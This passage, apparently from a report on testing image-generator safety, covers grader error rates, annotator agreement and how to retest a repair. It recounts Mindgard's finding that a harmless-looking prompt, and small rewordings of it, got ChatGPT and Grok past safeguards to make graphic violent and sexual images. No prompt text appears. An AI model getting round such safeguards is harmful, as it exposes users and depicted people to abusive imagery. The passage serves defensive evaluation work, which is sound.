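NudeNet missed most of the violations, and InternVL2 flagged many harmless pictures. Q16 is the riskiest for comparing versions because its errors change with the generator. If DALL·E 3 and GPT-Image-2 each produced 100 violating pictures, these rates imply that Q16 would flag about 211 pictures from the first and 24 from the second. The newer model would seem far safer even though it produced just as many violations. The exact rates depend on which pictures the researchers sampled, many of which were unusually hard to judge.

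A grader can also make an improvement look smaller than it is. Suppose it catches 70% of unsafe pictures and wrongly flags 2% of safe ones. In a test with 10,000 pictures, an update reduces the number of unsafe ones from 1,000 to 100, a 90% drop. The number of flags falls only 70%, from 880 to 268, because 198 of the remaining flags are on safe pictures.

People should therefore review every picture that the grader flags, plus a random sample of those it accepts, without knowing which version made them. The sample has to be large. If Sunburst's test had 3,112 prompts, about 2,400 of them produced pictures that the grader called safe. Even if reviewers found no violations in a sample of 300, there could still be about 24 among the 2,400, in addition to the 34 already counted.

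Human labels aren't certain either. Kharlapenko and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when annotators agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.46 to 0.57 for nudity and only 0.24 to 0.38 for hate, violence, self-injury and suicide. In those categories, a small difference between two versions may reflect disagreement among annotators more than a change in the system. Clearer written criteria would probably help more than a larger test, and cases on which reviewers still disagree should be counted separately.

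### Retesting a repair

In May 2026, the security company Mindgard told OpenAI that a harmless-looking prompt could make ChatGPT produce graphic violent and sexual pictures. Mindgard's researchers believe OpenAI then tried to block the prompt, but they found minor changes got around the block. OpenAI added more safeguards in June after the BBC asked about the problem, but the researchers said small changes still worked, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Rushes To Stop ChatGPT Creating Fake 'S\*\* Crime Scene' Images*.

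Mindgard had already reported another weakness in January, involving sexualized pictures of real people. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the researchers then showed the BBC a new picture made another way, according to Capital FM's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*. These accounts come mainly from Mindgard and don't give failure rates from before and after the repairs. The repairs may have stopped many attempts, though not all.

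A provider that tests only the reported prompt can't tell whether it has fixed the underlying weakness or only blocked one wording. Before the repair, someone other than the developers should write variations of the prompt and hide some of them from the developers. If the developers work with all of them, the repaired system may handle those wordings well and still fail on new ones. The system must handle at least 59 hidden variations without a failure to support a claim that fewer than 5% of similar prompts still get past the safety checks, and the claim applies only to the kinds of variation in the set.

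The retest should also include allowed prompts that resemble the reported one, since a broad block can cause many false refusals. It should cover every product that might share the weakness. In July, Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reported that the prompt also worked on Grok, a competitor's system, so a provider has good reason to test its own older models and its API too. Once the repair passes, the provider can add the hidden variations to the regular test set to check whether a later update brings the weakness back, but it will then need new hidden variations for the next repair.
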